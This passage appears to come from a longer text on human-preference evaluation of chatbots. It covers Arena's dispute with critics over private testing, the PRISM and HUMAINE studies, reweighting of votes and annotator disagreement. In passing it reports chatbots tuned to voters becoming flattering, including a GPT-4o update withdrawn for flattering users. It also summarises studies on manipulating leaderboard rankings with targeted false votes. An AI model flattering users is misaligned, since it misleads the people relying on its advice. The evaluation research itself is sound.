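Arena disputed six of the paper's claims in a public reply, and the largest dispute is over the gain from private testing. Arena objected that the researchers had made up the spread in their simulation. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in. For 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the method used above gives 14 points and the paper's upper limit is 18, so the two sides roughly agree on the gain from luck but disagree about how much real variants differ in quality. Arena has the private scores that could show this, but its reply doesn't include them.

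Arena is right that the effect of luck fades. If the laboratory's ten variants had 1,200 votes each and the winner then collected 2,000 new ones, pooling all the votes would cut the average excess in its score from 15 points to about 6. Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the laboratory had tested more than ten models in parallel, so the laboratory in the example, with exactly ten, would be exempt. One version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* goes further and treats any score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

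The second dispute concerned an experiment on the live site. Cohere had submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, since each was roughly 20 points either way. With margins that wide, two identical models will score about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the result also supports the researchers' complaint, because chance alone had put four models between the copies, and a laboratory could have kept the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

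Arena also objected to the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. In the paper's revised estimates, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data, and models that people can download under more restrictive licences received another 29.7%. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. Proprietary models still received 61.4% of the data.

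Two more objections about favouritism were that Arena turned smaller companies away and that these companies didn't know what was on offer. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This reply answers the first objection well but the second less well, because in it Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories.

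Finally, Arena rejected the claim that training on its data could improve performance by 112%. That figure is the relative rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% in an experiment judged by GPT-4o. Arena pointed out that no human had voted in the experiment, but offered no estimate of its own. The objection is fair if the figure is read as a gain in Arena score, though GPT-4o's verdicts still make it likely that the data helps.

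Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it differs from the uncertainty-based method that Chiang and colleagues had published.

The researchers had asked Arena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena agreed to label retired models clearly, but said it had always published results only for models the public can use. In its later *FAQ*, Arena argues that companies test many variations privately anyway, and that testing them on Arena gives the public a say. This is a reason to allow private testing, but it doesn't justify keeping the scores private. Arena could publish all the scores after a launch, or at least the number of variants, so that readers could allow for luck themselves.

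### How few votes decide first place

Even an honestly reported rank can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for the ones that most affected the top rankings. Removing two of them made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers were looking for the worst case and the two models were almost tied. Huang and colleagues found that MT-Bench rankings were much more robust, which they credit to its expert annotators and carefully written prompts. Wider gaps between the models would also make a ranking more robust.

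*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) confirms that changing well under 1% of the votes can put a new model first on several chatbot leaderboards, if the votes are chosen for that purpose. Similar numbers of random changes barely affected the overall order. Putting a new model first with a margin of error that didn't overlap its rival's took about 13 times as many targeted changes on average. The range of ranks that Arena now shows is therefore more useful to readers than which model is first.

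*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to manipulate the rankings, using about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. Single strategies raised a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combined strategies by up to 45. The paper attributes this weakness to the Bradley–Terry method itself, so even a leaderboard run in good faith has it.

But the researchers worked with stored votes, and their false votes made up as much as a tenth of the dataset. An attacker on the live site would have to get past Arena's checks for suspicious voting, and would need many more votes to have the same effect on today's larger totals. The results show that the method is vulnerable, but they don't show that anyone has moved a model 45 places on Arena.

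### Whether pleasing the voters is a fault

False votes misrepresent what people prefer, and hardly anyone would defend them. Selective reporting starts from real preferences but inflates scores with luck that won't last. Tuning a chatbot to voters' tastes, by contrast, gives them replies they like better. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, its high rank would have fairly reflected how people voted, including any preference for its emoticons.

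Arena takes roughly this view. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it said that large gains have to come from real improvements to a model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. There are good reasons for this view, since people use chatbots by choice and a company that learns what they enjoy is doing its job. There is also little evidence that tuning does harm. In the Cohere experiment, the model trained mostly on Arena data lost only 0.6 percentage points on MMLU, and nobody measured whether its replies had become less truthful or more flattering.

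Arena voters may not resemble the people who will use the chatbot. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A school choosing a chatbot for its English department would learn little from a model's success with those voters.

Voters also judge a reply soon after reading it. The man with the café plan preferred the reply that praised his vision, and a laboratory that tunes its chatbot on many votes like his will get a chatbot that praises weak plans. Further tuning could raise its score while making its advice worse. The same overoptimisation can happen with a reward model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that same April because it flattered users too much.

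So tuning a model to voters is a fault when they like replies that don't serve users' interests, and readers can't tell from an Arena score alone when that happens. It is also a fault when a company uses the score to support a different claim. Meta cited the score of 1417 as evidence that Maverick had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", but the votes showed only that people liked the replies of the experimental version, which they couldn't download.

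## PRISM and HUMAINE: how rankings depend on who is asked

Arena's votes can't show how closely its voters resemble other people, because the voters are anonymous volunteers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looks for differences between groups in about 136,000 Arena votes from 2025, using the language of the prompt as the only clue to a voter's group. The order of some pairs of models differed between languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also reports that rankings differ more between languages than between kinds of task or random samples of votes. But a Polish voter may be choosing the model that writes better Polish, and a prompt's language doesn't reveal the voter's age or education. To learn more, researchers had to recruit people and ask about their backgrounds.

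### PRISM: ratings with a person attached

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for online research. Two samples of at least 300 people each roughly matched the UK and US populations on age, ethnicity and gender. The other participants came from 33 national studies, with quotas to keep Europeans and North Americans from dominating. All participants had to speak English, and the sample as a whole still skewed white, Western and educated.

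Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, in 50 words or fewer so that length would not decide the result. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

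Most people in the survey agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, and the average importance ratings for these qualities ranged from 86 to 89 out of 100. They were divided over whether it should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a particular reply. For example, the man with the café plan might sincerely say in a survey that he wants honest advice, and then pick the reply that praises him.

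People from different groups also raised somewhat different subjects. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between 22 topics and participants' age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region, controlling for conversation type. About 11% of the possible links were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people talked more about gender, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Still, every topic drew a mixture of people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question also disagreed about the replies.

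PRISM's conversations date from late 2023, so its rankings are of historical interest only, but they varied considerably with the sample. A small Llama model fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 dropped four among those in the United States. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since random samples of 100 participants barely separated the top ten models.

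Rankings also depended on the topic of conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in ordinary ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. This makes it hard to explain why OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Arena's votes. PRISM had a broader range of participants, but it also steered them towards controversial topics, which models often refuse to discuss, and refusals lowered ratings.

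Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose one chatbot for everybody. They drew panels from the UK and US samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole sample liked that model. Panels of ten chose badly more often than panels of 100. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for people who weren't white.

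When the most popular model in the US sample was among the four on screen, participants rated it highest 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but in most cases participants still preferred one of the other models.

### HUMAINE: 22 groups and five verdicts

Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE to make this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with 23,404 participants and 28 models. They work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that anonymous volunteers aren't enough. They released the data, so others can check the analysis.

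The team recruited from 22 groups. In both the United States and the United Kingdom there were three age bands and four ethnic groups, along with three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. A Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belonged to three groups and could take part, with pay, once for each. Participants chose their own subject and typed each message once, and it went to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three exchanges they said which model was better, or called a tie, on five dimensions:

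- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety
- overall winner

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 qualities. The ratings for different qualities overlapped so heavily that the researchers could reduce the 30 to four.

To turn the verdicts into a ranking, the team extended the Bradley–Terry model in two ways. The first was to give each chatbot a general skill and a small adjustment for each group of raters. For a particular rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

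η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments of A − adjustments of B) / √3

where each chatbot's adjustments are added up over the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps three sets of adjustments on the same scale as one. The other extension, named after the statistician Roger Davidson, makes room for ties through a number ν, which is larger for dimensions on which people often see no difference:

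P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Suppose A and B have equal skill, but people over 55 like A a little more, with an adjustment of 0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. If all other adjustments for A and B are zero, A's advantage with these raters is 0.3 / √3, or about 0.17. With ν at 0.22, the formulas give 53% of the verdicts to A, 37% to B, and 10% to ties. With ν at 3.7, A gets 21%, B gets 15%, and nearly two thirds are ties.

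The model is also hierarchical, meaning it estimates from all the votes how much age groups differ in general, and uses that estimate when setting each group's adjustments. If age makes little difference overall, the model pulls all the age adjustments towards zero, so a few odd votes from a small group are less likely to be mistaken for a real difference in taste.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. Given the votes and the statistical assumptions, there was a 95.6% chance (the posterior probability) that its true overall score was the highest of the 28 models. This doesn't mean that 95.6% of people preferred it. The leaderboard has since grown, and Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, counted 54 models in July, with several Google models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 near the top.

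Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these differences are noise. However, noise would have affected all three kinds of group, so it doesn't easily explain why age stands out. But Prolific's *HUMAINE* says of the first release, which covered 27 of the models, that group differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top ranks.

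About 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% for overall winner. All other dimensions produced a winner more often than not. The high tie rate is poor evidence that the models are equally safe, because most conversations were ordinary requests for information that gave the models no chance to behave badly. Participants also had no "doesn't apply" button, so someone who had asked for a soup recipe would probably call a tie.

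### Reweighting the votes

HUMAINE recruited similar numbers from each of its groups, although the groups differ greatly in size in the population. To correct for this, the team used post-stratification, which reweights a sample so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Suppose 1,000 people compare chatbots A and B, and younger people are overrepresented:

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Prefer A |
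|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| 55 and over | 20% | 40% | 35% |

In the raw sample, A gets 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 35%, which is 51%, and wins. When the age groups are weighted by their shares of the population, A gets 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 35%, which is 47%, and B wins. Each younger person's vote now counts as 0.75 of a vote and each older person's as two. The weighted result is less precise because it depends heavily on only 200 older people. By the usual approximation, the 1,000 reweighted votes give about as much precision as 800 unweighted ones.

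HUMAINE applies the same principle but reweights each chatbot's adjustments instead of the votes. It describes the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political weights must come from another source.

Reweighting can't correct for leaving a group out of the sample, because that group has no votes to reweight. HUMAINE has no participants in Nigeria or Japan, so it can't estimate what people there would prefer, whatever weights it uses.

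It also assumes that the people sampled from a group resemble the rest of that group. Pensioners who take paid studies online are probably more comfortable with computers than other pensioners. If only 25% of all older people preferred A, rather than the 35% in the sample, A's true share would be 43%, and no adjustment for age would reveal the error. Combinations of traits can also cause errors, because HUMAINE's model adds separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. When Petrova and colleagues examined how often people called ties, adding separate effects worked well for age and politics in the United States, where particular combinations explained only 7% of the variation between groups. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, combinations explained 50%, although some were very small, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations.

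Age groups may also vote differently because they write different prompts. Suppose that people of all ages prefer A for programming 65% of the time and for medical questions 35% of the time. If two thirds of younger people's questions are about programming and the rest are about medicine, while older people ask only about medicine, A will win 55% of the younger votes and 35% of the older ones. These are the figures in the table, even though age has no effect on taste in this example. Reweighting still correctly estimates which chatbot the population would prefer for the things it now asks. But a 70-year-old who wants to learn programming should choose A, even though the ranking for her age group favours B. Evaluators can test whether tastes or prompts explain the difference by having both groups judge replies to the same prompts.

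Knowing who voted doesn't make a ranking representative either. In September 2025 the data company Scale AI launched Showdown, a leaderboard based on comparisons that occasionally appear while people use its chat application for their own purposes. Scale AI advertised "representative rankings from a global user base" and can verify each person's country, age, education and profession. The votes come from people who work for Scale as contributors. They vote voluntarily and without pay, and get free access to expensive models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) puts their median age at 31, with 88.6% holding a college degree and only 7.4% aged 55 or older. Scale's method corrects for the length, formatting and loading time of replies, but doesn't reweight the users to match a population.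 Showdown's rankings may therefore represent Scale's contributors well, but not the world's adults.

The two leaderboards still show some of the same broad patterns. In March 2026, Scale AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Chat joint first and GPT-5 24th out of 26. In July, Bhatia ranked them 11th and 42nd out of 54 on HUMAINE. Two very different groups of people clearly preferred the model OpenAI had tuned for conversation, so careful sampling matters less when the gap between models is this wide than when it is narrow.

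### When every chatbot leans the same way

Even a perfect sample of people can choose only between the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, examined how much those replies differ, using two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs. The first scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put personal autonomy first.

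The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Participants saw everyday requests with four replies to each. The researchers had selected two replies to represent opposite values and a third to strike a balance, while the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply. People's choices spread widely across both value scales in every country. The researchers also had 21 models answer the same requests freely, and nearly all the English replies leaned secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the region the models covered.

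The 41% figure doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with a current chatbot, because the main analysis left out every case in which a participant picked the ordinary Llama reply. Each person's score also rested on only about seven choices per scale, if the requests were evenly divided, and even random choices would have produced some spread in the scores. The evidence about the models is firmer. In sets of four ordinary replies from one model, at least one reply was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one put security first 30% of the time.

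This affects anyone who collects votes. If both chatbots tell the café owner to follow his dream, a voter who wants him to put his family's security first can only choose the better-written encouragement, and the vote then looks like support for following dreams. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy in asking one model for four replies "that represent diverse values". At least one of the four was then traditional 60% of the time, and at least one put security first 53% of the time. Models trained on comparisons between these replies also learned to favour whichever values the researchers chose, while models trained on ordinary replies largely failed to. However, a GPT-4o judge picked the preferred replies, so this part of the study shows what models can learn from varied replies but not what people prefer.

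The team used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Part of the dataset is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers reserve the word "representative" for the YouGov survey, which also matched education and region.

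### Whose preferences should count

Better sampling can make a score represent a chosen group more faithfully, but someone still has to choose the group. Users are the obvious choice, because they know what they meant by a request, they live with the reply, and a company that sells a chatbot is trying to serve them. An evaluator who takes this view should sample the prompts people really send and reweight to match the chatbot's customers instead of the census. The evaluator must also decide whether someone who chats fifty times a day should count fifty times as much as someone who chats once. Weighting each conversation equally measures how well the service works as a whole, while weighting each person equally stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the score.

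The case for sampling citizens is that chatbots affect even people who never use them. They influence what voters read and how schools teach, and in a democracy everyone has an equal claim to a say in such things. The sample should then come from the whole adult population, with each person counted once. It should include people without internet access and non-users, like the roughly 16% of PRISM's participants who did not report ever having used a language model. Public ownership of a leaderboard doesn't ensure such a sample. The French government runs its own arena, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that self-selection and the mix of users and prompts influence its rankings. Citizens who never use a chatbot may have little basis for judging which of two replies about a spreadsheet is better, but they have a stronger claim to a say in how a chatbot should discuss an election.

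Some people have far more at stake in a chatbot's replies than the average citizen. The café owner's wife may lose her savings too, though she never sees either reply. Tenants can be affected when a landlord uses a chatbot to write to them, and patients when a doctor uses one to summarize their history. Kirk and colleagues point out that a user's preference can conflict with other people's interests, and their white panels show how an average can hide harm to a minority. An evaluator who gives priority to those affected would first list who bears the consequences of each use, then sample enough people from each group to report its results separately, however small its share of the population. Drawing up the list is hard because almost any reply affects somebody.

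The case for asking experts is strongest where other people can't easily tell whether a reply is right. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that healthcare professionals wrote only 11% of the health questions on Showdown, so most votes on medical replies there come from lay people. Software engineers also rated the Claude 4.5 models higher for programming than other people did. Profession affected preferences even after the researchers adjusted for topic, but engineers also ask harder questions within a topic, which may explain part of the difference.

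HUMAINE illustrates the opposite problem. In July 2026 it ranked GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI built for long technical work, 38th, below the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra at 27th. Fewer than 3% of HUMAINE's conversations involved technical help, according to Bhatia, so a programmer would learn little from that ranking. A study designed to sample experts would recruit people by qualification, keep to questions in each person's field and pay them for the time needed to check the answers.

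Medical expertise doesn't make someone a good judge of what a frightened patient can understand. A hospital choosing a chatbot could ask doctors whether its advice is correct and patients whether they can follow it, and score the two separately. It should reject any chatbot that fails the doctors' assessment, no matter how much patients like it. It should probably choose among the rest based on patients' preferences.

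## DICES and later rating studies: what to do when annotators disagree

Even a well-chosen group of people will disagree about many replies. If the hospital asks 200 patients and 120 prefer one reply, it still has to decide what to do about the other 80. Most evaluations collect only a few judgements per item, which makes it hard to tell how divided people are.

### A hundred verdicts on the same conversation

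*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the more detailed study, 123 Americans each judged the last reply in the same 350 conversations. They were recruited across 12 groups, which combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, leaving 104 judgements per conversation. The other study covered 990 conversations and 173 people in the United States and India.

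Annotators in the first study answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" counted as "unsafe". *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reprints a mild example from the larger study. A user says they are fine, and the chatbot ends by telling them they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. People might disagree about whether this is polite or cold to say to someone who could be in distress.

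Just over 60% of the judgements in the first study were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". If every conversation had divided people in those proportions, a majority vote would have labelled all 350 replies safe, even though a third of the annotators rated each one unsafe. The split varied between conversations, but a majority label of "safe" can still mean that 100 of 104 people chose it, or only 55. A company might reasonably withdraw a reply that a third of people consider unsafe, even if most don't mind it.

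The majority also disagreed with Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. These experts write the guidelines for annotators, so they may have applied a stricter policy or noticed dangers that other people missed.

Some of the disagreement may be accidental. With 16 questions, someone who mistakenly answers "yes" 1% of the time will call about 15% of safe replies unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere differences from mistakes and badly designed questions.

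### Why people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of mostly ordinary chatbot requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. Leaving aside pairs with only slight preferences, annotators favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these split pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, including these:

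| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on choosing a necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | A numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
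| Different ways of refusing | Two objections to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong method in a mathematics reply | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence only partly supports this, because a careless choice can look like a preference. An annotator who skims both replies may pick the longer one because it looks thorough, and the researchers would then record a disagreement about length. When three of the researchers sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, they did not fully agree either, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

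Better questions can remove some disagreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) first asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank two replies that both made sense, so the researchers instead asked whether each reply was reasonable, yes or no.

Other disagreements persist even among experts with a clear task. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's mapping service Amap, had three experts rate how human-like a chatbot's replies were. All three gave the same rating to only 51.1% of 712 replies. For example, one expert might find a brief reply cold while another thinks it respects the user's privacy.

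### How automatic judges treat split items

A good reward model should give two replies very different scores when nearly everyone prefers the same one, and similar scores when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual models do this poorly. In one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better reply and 1.22 when they were split. The average difference was 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one reply and some the other. A chatbot trained with this reward model would therefore be rewarded nearly as much for pleasing one side when people are divided as for pleasing everyone.

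A language-model judge had a similar problem. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73% of the pairs on which people agreed and 74% of those on which they were split. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner slightly less often when people were split (57%) than when they agreed (65%).

The judge's choices also favoured particular policies. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should answer or refuse, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. In six contested cases from another benchmark, WildBench, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost in five of them. A developer who relied on such a judge might conclude that asking for clarification is a fault. These results come from 2024 and may not hold for newer judges.

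More recent evidence comes from UPHELD, the dataset that Subasic and colleagues built at the freelance marketplace Upwork. Professional writers produced everyday dialogues, such as a customer cancelling a subscription, and language models proposed alternative next turns. Five annotators compared each proposal with the writer's own version for content and style, and said whether it was reasonable. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The researchers then measured how often a language-model judge matched the most common human answer:

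| Annotators giving the most common answer | Judge's 1-to-5 rating matched | Judge's yes-or-no verdict matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 76% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 38% | 80% |
| All 5 | 63% | 93% |

The items people agree on may be easier. As a check, the researchers included random replies and rewordings of the writer's own turn, and annotators agreed most about these. A judge's average score therefore depends heavily on how many clear-cut items the test contains.

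### The highest accuracy a judge can reach

Suppose five annotators compare a blunt reply and a kind reply to the café owner, and three prefer the blunt one. A judge that has to pick one reply can agree with at most 60% of them, and only by picking the blunt one.

The ceiling for a whole test is the average share of annotators in the majority. If a test has 100 pairs, of which 25 are unanimous, 35 are split 4 to 1 and 40 are split 3 to 2, the ceiling is

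0.25 × 100% + 0.35 × 80% + 0.40 × 60% = 77%

A judge that matches 75% of the individual verdicts is therefore close to perfect on this test, although it appears to be wrong a quarter of the time. Comparing the judge only with the majority verdicts would raise the maximum possible score to 100%, but the score would no longer show how many people disagreed with the judge.

Small panels make the ceiling on a judge's agreement with annotators look higher than it is. If the public is evenly divided over a pair of responses, a panel of five will still produce a majority of at least three, and that majority will average about 69% of the panel. A judge could match only 50% of new annotators on average.

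Evaluators often compare a judge's accuracy with how often two people agree, but that rate is usually lower than the ceiling, the highest accuracy any judge could reach. When the public is split 80 to 20, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that sides with the majority matches 80% of people. InstructGPT's reward model was about 72% accurate, nearly matching the 73% rate at which its annotators agreed. If annotators were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair of responses, the ceiling was also about 73%. If they were split in the same ratio on every pair, it was about 84%, and the reward model could have improved by about 12 percentage points.

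### Telling taste from carelessness

If evaluators treat all disagreement as information, they may excuse careless work. An annotator who clicks at random will also disagree with others, but that disagreement doesn't help evaluate the chatbot.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. They agreed barely more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators, averaged 0.07.

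The researchers attribute this mainly to taste. The students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. For six of the seven students, at least one quality closely tracked their overall choice (kappa between 0.47 and 0.83). The important qualities differed between students. Two relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to most of the qualities.

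These patterns make random clicking unlikely, but they don't rule out haste. A student who quickly picked a favourite and then gave it credit for every quality would also look consistent. The study also cites three pairs on which all seven students agreed, as a sign that they could recognise clear differences. This is weak evidence, because seven people choosing at random would all agree on about one pair in 60. The students also couldn't call a tie, so they may have had no preference in some of the pairs.

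The study also compared the students with a set of language-model judges. The judges favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while the students gave it 55.2% of their votes. This gap is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because if 55% of readers preferred the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority would choose it 100% of the time. The stories by two DeepSeek models are stronger evidence, because the reasoning model won only 42.9% of the students' votes but the judges preferred it in 95% of pairs.

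Repeat judgements are a more direct test of carelessness. An evaluator can show annotators some of the same pairs a few weeks later, with the replies in the opposite order. An annotator who repeats 95% of their verdicts has a stable view, even if they disagree with the others on half the pairs, while one who repeats only 55% is close to guessing. The gap should be short, because people's standards can shift over several months.

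Annotators' stated reasons also help to separate differences in taste from mistakes. Rejecting the blunt reply to the café owner because it is harsh is a matter of taste, but an annotator who says it never mentions customer numbers, when it does, hasn't read it properly. The students in the story study could explain their choices, but they made 420 overall choices and left only 112 comments.

Evaluators can also check whether an annotator's habits hold across items by learning them from half of the annotator's verdicts and predicting the rest. A preference for short replies should carry over to new pairs, but a habit of clicking on the left would too, so evaluators must vary the order of the replies. Aroyo and colleagues excluded people who gave every conversation the same label. This simple filter catches inattentive annotators but could also exclude someone who sincerely saw nothing unsafe.

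### Discarding or settling split items

After evaluators have dealt with careless work, they must decide what to do with the remaining disagreement. The simplest method is to collect several judgements per item, set a minimum level of agreement, and drop the items that fall below it. HelpSteer2 did this in its original release, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore the missing items to study them. Evaluators can also send split items to an expert for a final decision. For DICES, one expert labelled each of the 350 conversations and a panel of five checked the label.

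Having an expert decide is right when a fact or a written rule settles the matter. If three of five annotators believe that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases raise mortgage costs, their majority doesn't make it true. Dropping split items makes sense for testing whether a judge can recognise clear differences, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general tests that use language-model judges. But dropping them is a poor way to find out how well a chatbot serves people, because it removes requests like the café owner's, where the chatbot's phrasing matters a lot.

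Lin and colleagues keep the split items but hold their automatic judge to a looser standard on them. The judge must match the experts where all three agree, but elsewhere its verdict only has to be one that a reasonable person could give. This is sensible, but three experts are too few to establish a consensus. If 70% of experts would call a reply good and 30% would call it poor, three chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time. Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, all three experts gave a reply passing or good ratings, but the automatic judge objected that it offered a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. The objection was a good one, and a rule that accepted only verdicts within the experts' range might have rejected the judge's verdict.

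### Estimating each annotator's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for combining judgements from people who make different kinds of mistakes. Applied to safety ratings, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each reply as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator with these guesses to estimate how often they call a safe reply unsafe and an unsafe reply safe.
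3. Use those error rates to calculate the probability that each reply is safe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. Ann calls a reply unsafe, while Ben and Cleo call it safe. If safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the weight for "unsafe" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and the weight for "safe" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that the reply is unsafe is 0.144 / 0.180, or 80%, so the method labels it unsafe even though two of the three annotators called it safe.

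In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) keep the 80% as partial credit, where the usual version would round it to "unsafe". They tested whether this makes rankings depend less on who the annotators are. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human judgements of six chatbots, leaving out random annotators changed their rankings less than it changed majority-vote rankings, though both methods put the six chatbots in the same order. On a small medical dataset with two annotators, their method was slightly less stable than majority voting.

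This approach is right when a correct answer exists and annotators differ in skill, such as when checking whether a summary matches its source. It is risky for matters of taste, because it assumes that each item has a true label and treats departures from it as errors. If most annotators enjoy flattery and a few consistently reject it, the method may treat the few as unreliable and give their ratings less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models can obscure minority views.

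### Predicting how people will divide

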